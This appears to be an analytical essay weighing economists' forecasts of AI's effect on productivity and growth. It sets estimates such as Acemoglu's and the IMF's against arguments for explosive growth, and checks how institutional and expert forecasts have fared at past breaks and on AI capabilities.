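The OECD's estimates are higher. *Miracle or Myth* gives a range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, or roughly 2.5 to 6% over a decade. The OECD's economists also start from savings on individual tasks, exposure to AI and adoption, but they put these into a model of many industries that buy from one another, so that cheaper legal work, for example, also lowers costs for builders. The model also allows for an opposite effect, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of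 spending and hold back average productivity growth.

Misch and colleagues report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with different assumptions and found that the US gain could be ten times as large as Acemoglu estimated.

Merali gets the largest figure, about 20% over ten years. It rests on an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, most with one of 13 language models and the rest without any. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Workers with AI earned 81% more per minute from their basic pay, because they finished sooner, and each year of progress in the models reduced the time a task took by about a further 8%. Merali extends that trend to the middle of the coming decade and arrives at workers 175% more productive than those without AI. He then calculates:

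0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

This is about 28 times Acemoglu's result, but the two calculations differ in more than their data. Merali leaves out the 23%, arguing that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That alone multiplies the result by more than four. He also enters a productivity gain where the formula calls for a cost saving. The difference is small for an effect the size of Acemoglu's 27%, which also came from early productivity experiments, but large for an effect of 175%. A worker who is 175% more productive finishes the same work in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour. Using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7% over the decade, and restoring the 23% as well reduces the gain to about 1.7%.

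Using newer evidence on savings in the same calculation slightly more than doubles Acemoglu's estimate. The rest of the increase depends mainly on what share of the exposed tasks firms will find worth automating. Misch and colleagues cite an estimate that the share could reach 80% if AI services became cheap and widely available. With that figure and the 64% saving, the gain would be 5.8%.

Merali's savings may not carry over to all exposed work either. His tasks were short, and AI helped much less with those that required several steps and outside software, where the yearly improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. But participants had only a chatbot with few tools, so the experiment may understate what AI could already do. On analytical tasks, the strongest models working alone received grades above 6 out of 7, while people using them averaged about 4.3, much the same as people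 using weak models. Experiments that measure how much AI helps workers can therefore miss what it could do alone.

Even at face value, the highest of these results, a 20% gain over ten years, adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. That would be a remarkable boom, but it is far from explosive growth.

### Shared numbers and fixed capabilities

The estimates look like separate pieces of research that mostly agree. The inputs show how much they have in common.

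| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Labour cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% over ten years |
| Misch and colleagues, Europe (preferred) | Eloundou data, broader measure | 18% on average | 27% | 1.1% over five years |
| Arnon, US | 40%, from Eloundou data | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Merali, US | 20% | All | Productivity gain of 175% instead | 20% over ten years |

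All four estimates use exposure figures from Eloundou and colleagues. Three also take the share worth automating, 23%, from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, though Misch and colleagues lower it to 18% because European wages give firms less reason to save labour. That study covered computer vision, which is software that interprets images, but the three estimates apply its result to language models, which have quite different costs. If 23% is badly wrong for language models, all three are wrong in the same direction. Their agreement therefore deserves less weight than agreement between independent estimates would.

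*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) argues more generally that researchers seldom estimate the formula's inputs directly, especially how the gains change as AI spreads to more tasks and firms. The inputs could be too low, but they may also be too high, since Danish records show that chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings and hours despite the large savings in experiments.

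In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham made a different criticism, that many forecasts of AI's effect on growth assume no further progress in AI. Such forecasts are conditional on AI staying as capable as it is today while firms gradually learn to use it. Short-timeline forecasters think AI will become more capable, so they could accept every number in these forecasts without changing their minds.

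The criticism fits some of the studies better than others. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts and sets out the main assumptions behind 12. The criticism fits Misch and colleagues exactly, since they say in a footnote that they hold both AI's capabilities and its rate of adoption constant. Acemoglu's estimated savings come from experiments with early systems, and Merali criticises earlier estimates for treating capabilities as fixed. Arnon allows for some progress, with labour savings that rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. But 40% is still modest for AI that could do most cognitive work, and he leaves out any effect of AI on innovation. Merali extends the recent trend in AI's progress, but his method still cannot produce explosive growth. Better assumptions about progress would raise the estimates, but the formula would still limit how high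 they could go.

### When the choice of method is a judgement

Economists who read conservative forecasts as disbelief in near-term transformative AI have a good answer to much of this. They can argue that Acemoglu chose a formula with a ceiling freely, and that he would have chosen a model that allowed for transformation if he had thought AI might transform the economy within ten years. On this view, his choice of method reflects a considered belief that AI's effects will be small enough for Hulten's theorem to apply.

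Acemoglu's case offers some support for this. He expects limited gains because much work depends on context that is hard for AI to learn. In a remark that Cunningham quotes, he calls a gain of half a percent in ten years better than nothing but disappointing compared with what people in the industry promise. He had plainly heard those promises and did not believe them. Critics think he dismissed them too quickly, though even a brief dismissal shows what he thinks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that he claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy and then dismisses the most important ones in a single sentence.

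The IMF paper is harder to interpret. Misch and colleagues say they chose five years instead of Acemoglu's ten partly because they think transformational effects "could indeed arise" over longer periods. This suggests they thought a transformation before about 2030 was unlikely enough to ignore, which slightly supports the disbelief reading. But they assume that AI capabilities will stay constant for those five years and don't argue for it. The paper also includes the usual notice that its views are not necessarily the IMF's.

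Economists can choose a method for practical reasons. Acemoglu's formula is simple and well known, the data for it already exist, and using it makes results easy to compare with his. A central bank economist with three months to estimate AI's effect might well choose it without any firm view about explosive growth.

Models that produce explosive growth are no better a guide to what their makers believe. Cunningham includes GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. On its default settings, growth reaches 30% a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He thinks such growth will take longer and that the model may be wrong.

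If an economist chose the formula because she already thought a transformation unlikely, her judgement is the evidence, and it is as strong as her reasons for it. The 0.7% adds almost nothing, because anyone who used the formula with those inputs would have got a small number. A reader who lowers their estimate of the chance of a transformation once for the economist's opinion and again for the published figure has counted one opinion twice. If the economist chose the formula for convenience, the reader learns very little from the figure about what she thinks AI will do.

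## Whether the economists' reasons support their disbelief

Economists who do not expect explosive growth tend to give five reasons: new technologies spread slowly; the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest; energy, chips and construction are in short supply; governments will regulate AI; and no rich economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Some of these are also reasons to doubt that very capable AI will arrive soon, while others concern only how it would affect the economy.

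### Slow diffusion

Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power. It came into use in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and finished replacing it in the 1940s. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, gives other examples. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but those in the Corn Belt took another 20 years to adopt them widely. Telephone companies needed nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards. Even the 20 years AI Frontiers gives for computers is much longer than five years.

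Explosive growth could occur even if firms took years to adopt AI, because the effect of a lag depends on the size of the total gain. Rinehart therefore goes too far in concluding that it would require frictionless, immediate adoption. Suppose AI eventually made output a hundred times as large. If that took 50 years, growth would average 9.6% a year, nearly three times the IMF's forecast for the world in 2027. If it took 17 years, growth would average 31% a year.

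The best reply to the historical cases comes from *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and that firms had to make many costly changes at once to benefit from them. AI that can do everything a person can would need fewer changes, since firms could give it a job much as they would a new employee.

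This works for AI that can take over a whole job. If a system can do only four-fifths of a job, the firm still has to work out who does the rest. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect a delay in growth, though not in AI capabilities.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain how bottleneck tasks limit growth. They treat the economy as a set of tasks, all essential. The elasticity of substitution measures how far a surplus of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below one, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. When it is close to zero, total output is hardly larger than the scarcest task allows. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3.

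They think it is low partly because of what happened with computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing power got cheaper faster than businesses found uses for it, as one would expect if other tasks were holding businesses back.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by only 18% if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth.

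The result depends heavily on the elasticity, the share of tasks automated and what the displaced workers do next. Suppose an economy has many equal tasks with the same number of workers on each, and call the amount done on each task 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, which keeps the arithmetic simple, total output is the harmonic mean of these amounts, or the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals.

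When a share *s* of the tasks becomes free, the economy can have unlimited amounts of them, so their reciprocals fall to zero. If the workers who did those tasks don't move to other tasks, the remaining tasks still have reciprocals of 1, the average over all tasks is 1 − *s*, and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*). If the workers do move, each remaining task has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers as before, so its reciprocal falls to 1 − *s*. The average over all tasks is then (1 − *s*)², and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*)².

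| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put (start = 1) | Growth over ten years, % a year | Output if workers move (start = 1) | Growth over ten years, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.3 | 1.56 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2 | 4 | 14.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 25.9 | 100 | 58.5 |

These rates are in addition to the growth the economy would have had anyway. For automation alone to produce 30% growth a year for ten years, AI would have to automate about 93% of tasks if displaced workers don't move to other tasks, or 73% if they do. Someone who forecasts modest growth from AI is therefore assuming that people will still do much of the work, or that automation will take much longer than ten years.

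Jones and Tonetti's 18% matches the case in which displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks. For any elasticity σ below one, output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to the power σ/(1 − σ). If the workers do move, the power becomes 1/(1 − σ). With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, moving would raise the gain from 18% to about 78%, provided that the displaced workers were as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. That assumption may fail, at least at first, because many displaced lawyers, for example, would be poor electricians.

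Treating automated tasks as free is another simplification, and it makes the gains look too large because AI needs chips to run. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same formulas but estimate that the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most about 100 million AI workers as capable as people. The table's larger figures would require far more hardware.

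Even if automation proceeds at a steady pace, the growth it causes rises sharply as fewer tasks remain. Suppose AI takes over another 1% of all tasks each year and workers move to the remaining tasks. In the example above, output grows by 2% in the first year, by about 4% in the year AI's share goes from 50% to 51%, and by 23% in the year it goes from 90% to 91%. Erdil and Besiroglu use a graph to make the same point, that the last tasks add the most growth because automating them removes the last bottlenecks. Ordinary growth figures are therefore compatible with an economy that has already automated half its work.

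Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. In one simulation, machines improve as fast as they have across US business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. If they do, growth eventually slows to about the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

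The simulated pace of automation is based on estimates of the past pace. Machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in the slow version and 4% in the fast one. Taking over half of those tasks within five years would require about 13% a year. Jones and Tonetti did not simulate that pace, so their results cannot rule it out. Their estimates of past automation are also rough. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

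Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains little specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. It also has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do and, largely for that reason, puts growth at 30% or more by 2040 in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

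### Energy, chips and construction

More AI workers would need more electricity, buildings and machines. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and buildings cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before energy or land ran short, even if nobody learned to use them more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take almost 18 years.

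But the total supply of sunlight is a poor guide to how many power stations and chip factories companies can build in five years. The best precedent is China, where the economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help builders double that top speed. China, though, was catching up with richer countries and could copy existing technology.

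Chips may be the tightest limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to match one human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs at most *s*^(10/7) × $150,000, where *s* is the share of income the economy saves. With a saving rate of 20%, that maximum is about $15,000, so their best estimate only just allows explosive growth. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, the economy would have to save all its income to grow that fast. The price of a given level of chip performance has been halving about every two and a half years, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the effect of soaring demand on chip prices.

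These limits are strong evidence against explosive growth within five years but much weaker evidence against it within thirty. A shortage of chips or electricity would also delay more capable AI systems by slowing their training.

### Regulation

Clancy listed some rules that could slow AI down. Drug companies must run clinical trials, builders need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Voters may also insist that people make the final decisions in courts and politics. He expected governments to update these rules eventually, but slowly.

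Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gains from AI would be so large that governments would struggle to maintain restrictions. They cite England, which from the 1780s banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. They also expect restrictions on training to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Besiroglu said in the debate that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to a ten-thousandth of its starting level in ten years.

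The English case is a better guide to bans on spreading a technology than to rules about its use. A government that requires a human doctor to sign every prescription can enforce this by inspecting only its own hospitals and pharmacies. Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether regulation could hold growth down for decades, but a five-year forecast can come true because of rules that last only that long.

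Rules about how people use AI would affect growth and leave capability mostly untouched. Limits on large training runs would delay the systems themselves.

### No precedent in a rich economy

*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that US growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers all arrived in that time, and Clancy pointed out that none of them is easy to spot on a chart of growth. A decade of growth at 20% a year would equal about 90 years of growth at 2%.

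Growth theory offers a reason why AI might be different. If a country doubles its machines and its workers, it can produce twice as much with existing knowledge. The extra workers also come up with new ideas, which everyone can use at the same time, so output more than doubles. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas, and growth sped up. But companies cannot create more people by investing, and population growth has slowed. With AI workers, investment could increase the labour force directly, and growth could speed up again.

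In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, growth accelerates without limit if *r* + *d* > 1, where *r* measures how much research effort raises productivity and *d* measures how output responds when investment expands machines and AI workers together. For *r* they use 0.32, from US data. If doubling both machines and AI workers doubles output, *d* is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Shortages of land or energy would lower *d*, but it would have to fall below 0.68 to stop the acceleration.

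Clancy accepted that the models imply this but did not trust them in conditions so far from those economists built them for. His worry is sensible, but it applies equally to anyone who uses a model to rule out explosive growth. The historical record also lacks the most relevant case, a technology that could replace workers in general. Jones emphasizes weak links but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth.

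### Putting odds on the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and judge how likely each is to prevent it, assuming AI can do most or all of the work people do.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI down | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or physical capital runs short | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% |
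| Developers cannot make AI do what they intend | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | 1–10% |

They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%), and that putting it below 20% is unreasonable.

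Erdil and Besiroglu's table could support a lower figure than theirs. If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the midpoints of the ranges. Their estimate is higher because they expect the objections to be correlated. They think that if very capable AI can get round one obstacle, it can probably get round others, which is plausible but is a judgement about AI that nobody has built yet.

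Clancy took nearly the opposite view of how obstacles combine. He doubted that any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but he expected many of them together to prevent it. He noted that crops take time to grow, researchers have to wait for diseases to progress, and many jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. And if AI transforms some industries, their products become cheap and those industries shrink as a share of the economy. Besiroglu answered that researchers could run many experiments in parallel, such as launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and could replace other experiments with simulations. Clancy found much of this speculative.

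Clancy gave a 10–20% chance that, if AI could do most or all human tasks, growth would run at ten times its past rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, though he ended up thinking that anything from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Neither was predicting the next five years. Besiroglu expected rapid automation around the middle of the century, and his estimates with Erdil cover the whole century. Because Besiroglu contributed to both those estimates and the 65% figure, they are not independent support for explosive growth.

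### AI that speeds up AI research

Economists have also begun to study whether AI could speed up its own development, which would affect how soon very capable systems arrive. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines.

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists modelled this process in a 2026 paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of them describe their conclusions in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They write that an acceleration might stop early for lack of data, computing power or experiments, but they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least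 sure how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up as models become more capable, and they call their numerical estimates very loose.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the bottleneck argument to AI research itself, asking whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to become able to do more of the research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to people would hold back progress. It would also have to do more research with each chip, because otherwise the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

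Because ideas get harder to find, each kind of improvement has to outpace the growth in research effort. Tadepalli divides one rate by the other, and both ratios must exceed 1. For efficiency he gets:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The first number is the yearly growth in AI's efficiency and the second is the growth in research staff, both in logarithms. At that rate, each doubling of total research effort multiplies AI's efficiency by about 2.1, just above the required minimum of 2. The ratio for capability is 3.45, which is further above the minimum. He bases it on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months since 2023.

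Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Estimates of efficiency growth alone run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck, and it does not cover full automation of research.

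Bottlenecks therefore give economists a reason to doubt a sudden jump in capability as well as in growth, but so far not a decisive one.

### If AI surpasses people at most tasks

Some of the economists' reasons would still apply if AI and robots could do most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, but others are based on the assumption that this will not happen.

| Reason | How much would still apply | What it bears on |
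|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Some: AI could help firms reorganise, but trust, contracts and laws would take time to change | Growth |
| Bottleneck tasks | Little, except for work AI still cannot do or that people want from other people | Growth, and capability through AI research |
| Energy, chips and construction | Most, though robots could build faster | Both |
| Regulation | Nearly all | Growth, and capability if governments restrict training |
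| No precedent | Little, because earlier technologies did not replace workers in general | Growth |

How much growth to expect if AI surpasses people at "most" tasks depends heavily on the share of tasks. In the worked example, if AI frees 60% of tasks and workers move to other tasks, output grows by about 20% a year for ten years. At 95%, it grows by 82% a year, far more than construction or the supply of chips would allow. An economist who accepts that AI will surpass people at most tasks but still expects 3% growth ten years later therefore has to explain the low growth by slow diffusion, physical shortages or regulation.

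Economists know these subjects well. They have studied how firms adopt machines, how quickly countries can build and how licensing affects an industry, so their doubts about explosive growth within five years deserve considerable weight, even from someone who expects very capable AI next year.

The economists' doubts deserve less weight when they rest on predictions about which tasks AI will never do. Coey thinks weak links account for most of the gap between economists and AI optimists, but the strength of the weak-link argument depends on how many weak links remain and for how long. Whether robots will be able to rewire an old house by 2031 is an engineering question, and training in economics gives no particular advantage in answering it.

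## How institutional forecasts have fared at sharp breaks

How much weight economists' forecasts deserve depends on their track record as well as their reasons. If institutions have usually kept forecasting ordinary conditions until shortly before a sharp change, an ordinary forecast in 2026 is weak evidence that no such change is coming. Recessions are the best place to start because there have been enough of them to assess that record.

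### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The forecasts are the IMF's and the average of private forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics. The paper defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

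In April of the year before each of 153 recessions, private forecasters expected output to fall in 5 cases and the IMF in 6. On average, both expected growth of about 3%.

| Date of forecast | Recessions private forecasters missed | Recessions the IMF missed | False alarms, private forecasters | Chance of recession when private forecasters expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 11.4% |
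| October, year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 10.9% |
| April, same year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 5.8% |
| October, same year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 3.0% |

The last column is calculated from the counts in the study. Someone who knew only how common recessions were would have put the chance of one at 11.7%. Learning in April that private forecasters expected growth the next year should have lowered that to 11.4%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.97. That is closer to 1 than the 0.92 for the earlier reader who leaned towards the blind-spot reading. By October of the forecast year, a forecast of growth was strong evidence against a recession, but the year was nearly over.

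Forecasters partly anticipated these recessions. Between April and October of the year before each one, private forecasters lowered their growth forecast in 134 of the 153 cases, but by much too little. Readers would have learned more from the direction of the revisions than from waiting for a forecast below zero.

In a separate count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred. An and colleagues put that share at just over half. Brigden's list includes very small economies such as Nauru, which may account for some of the difference. He also said that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

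An and colleagues offer three explanations for why forecasters fail to predict recessions. Forecasters may lack the information, because data arrive late, models are poor or the cause is a surprise. They may lack the incentive to predict one, because a wrong prediction of recession could damage their reputation more than a correct one would help it. Or they may accept news too slowly, as the economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987.

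To choose between these explanations, An and colleagues looked at booms, which they defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average. A forecaster who fears causing panic has no obvious reason to hide a boom. Yet forecasters missed the booms too, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters lack information. If the same applies to AI, there is more reason to doubt that institutions would know a transformation was near than to doubt that they would admit it.

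There is also some evidence that forecasters are slow to accept news. When private forecasters had raised or lowered a forecast by one point over the winter, they tended to move it a further 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. For the IMF, the figure was 0.21 points. If forecasters used all their information straight away, one revision would not predict the next. The pattern disappeared in recession years, when forecasters revised faster but still too late.

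Forecasters also made much the same errors. The correlation between the IMF's errors and those of private forecasters was above 0.9, and a VoxEU column describes an extremely high correlation between OECD and private forecasts. These correlations support the earlier point that the institutions' forecasts are far from independent.

Recessions are imperfect analogues of a transformation. They end within a year or two, so a forecaster who waits for the data will miss much of the event, while a lasting change in growth leaves time to catch up. Many recessions also begin with a sudden shock, whereas AI companies release their systems in public and talk about them constantly. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to the results, though, so surprise crises do not fully explain them. Finally, growth in a typical recession falls about five percentage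 points below forecasts, whereas explosive growth would exceed them by more than 25 points, and forecasters might notice a change that large sooner.

### Lasting changes in growth

Britain had a lasting slowdown in productivity growth after the 2008 financial crisis. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) reports that output per hour worked grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the decade before the crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade after it. After ten years, output per hour was about 15% lower than it would have been at the earlier rate.

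The OBR, which the government set up in 2010, kept expecting a recovery in productivity growth. It acknowledges in its own *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* that its forecasts for trend productivity have repeatedly been too optimistic, and the IFS's *OBR successive forecasts for productivity growth and out-turn* (2025) makes the same judgement. In early 2025 the OBR's medium-term forecast was still 1.25%, which it justified as roughly halfway between the rates before and after the crisis, although productivity had hardly grown since the pandemic. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the OBR lowered its forecast that November to 0.7% for 2026, rising to 1.0% by 2030.

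Seventeen years after the break, the OBR, the official forecaster, was still adjusting to it. Its forecasts had been too optimistic. The institutions expect growth to return to something like its past average, which makes their forecasts too high after a slowdown and would make them too low after an acceleration.

IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* defended the OBR's patience, arguing that a downgrade in 2025 would be premature because the latest data matched the OBR's expectations and some of its past optimism coincided with low investment, austerity and post-Covid disruption. Two analysts quoted in City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* thought it wrong to assume that productivity would stay almost stagnant forever, partly because AI might raise it. If they are right, the OBR finished adjusting to the last break just as the next one began. But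 people also made hopeful arguments for a rebound throughout the 2010s, and it did not come.

US labour productivity had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, but in the second half of the 1990s that rate nearly doubled, largely because of computers. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected the economy to grow by a little over 2% a year. It grew by more than 4% in each of the next three years, all of which An and colleagues list as booms.

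By 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought the official statistics were missing a rise in productivity, and he argued against raising interest rates for that reason. His belief affected policy well before official growth projections reflected the rise. For AI, this suggests watching central bankers' arguments as well as their projections.

Solar forecasts by the International Energy Agency (IEA) are the best-known case of an official body repeatedly underestimating growth. In many editions of its yearly outlook from the 2000s and 2010s, the main scenario showed annual solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept climbing steeply. The next edition would start from the higher level and show them levelling off again.

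The IEA replies that its scenarios show what would happen under the policies governments have adopted or announced, and are not forecasts, and that governments kept adopting stronger policies. This is partly fair, since the IEA did describe the scenarios this way in its outlooks. But the scenarios also depend on cost assumptions, and solar panels became cheaper much faster than the IEA assumed, so new policies alone cannot excuse its long run of errors in the same direction.

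Even if the reply is entirely correct, it supports the blind-spot reading more than the disbelief reading. It would mean that the IEA could publish a flat line for solar without believing solar would stay flat, and that anyone who took the line as the agency's considered opinion was misled. But solar started from a tiny base and was only one source of energy. It could grow a hundredfold without visibly affecting a country's GDP, so the case is closer to a mistake about AI adoption than to one about economic growth.

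### Transformations that did not happen

Forecasters who ignore predictions of upheaval are often right. In the late 1990s, "new economy" enthusiasts claimed that computers and the internet had ended the business cycle or made old ways of valuing companies obsolete. The book *Dow 36,000*, published in 1999, predicted that the Dow Jones Industrial Average would more than triple within a few years. Share prices soon fell sharply, the United States was in recession by 2001, and the index did not reach 36,000 until 2021.

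An economist who dismissed all talk of a new economy in 1997 would have missed the rise in productivity. But the predicted revolution did not happen either, so a forecast of slightly faster growth would have been more accurate than a forecast of ordinary growth or of a revolution.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines might become able to do, not how many jobs would disappear. Newspapers repeated the figure for years. By 2025 the United States had many more jobs than in 2013, and an official forecaster who had planned for mass unemployment would have been badly wrong, although the two decades run until 2033. The case counts most heavily against people who turned a claim about capability into a prediction about employment, which is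 much like predicting explosive growth from very capable AI.

Better figures exist for two climate technologies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

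Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, and experts had expected 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

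Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants across the 38 questions. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Economic growth in rich countries is one such quantity.

Forecasters also predicted recessions that did not happen. Of the 13 recessions that private forecasters predicted in April of the year before, 8 were false alarms. The IMF did slightly worse, with 14 false alarms out of 20.

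It is reasonable to judge that most predicted transformations fail, though nobody keeps a full list of them and spectacular failures are easy to remember. The last great change in growth rates was the Industrial Revolution, and people have predicted another many times since.

Most predicted breaks do not happen, so a reader should start with a low probability of one before looking at any forecast. But an ordinary forecast is still weak evidence that no break is coming, because forecasters rarely signal breaks in advance. Someone could give explosive growth within five years a 2% chance because such events are rare, and still think the IMF's outlook gave her no reason to go below 2%.

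A prediction of upheaval can be a good reason to take the event more seriously even if the prediction is more likely wrong than right. Private forecasters' April predictions of a recession came true in 5 of 13 cases (38%). That is more than three times the ordinary frequency of recessions, although 13 cases are too few to give a reliable ratio.

### The record on AI capabilities

Experts have mostly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast AI performance on three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). They also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for the actual outcomes.

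| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent tests, since they come from one field and a single underestimate of language models could explain them all. But the pattern has continued. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the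 survey closed. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, so the score is a rough measure.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The measure stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

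In mid-2025, the most common view among the panel's superforecasters was that AI would rank by 2040 as a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Nine months later, the most common view was that it would rank as a technology of the century, like electricity.

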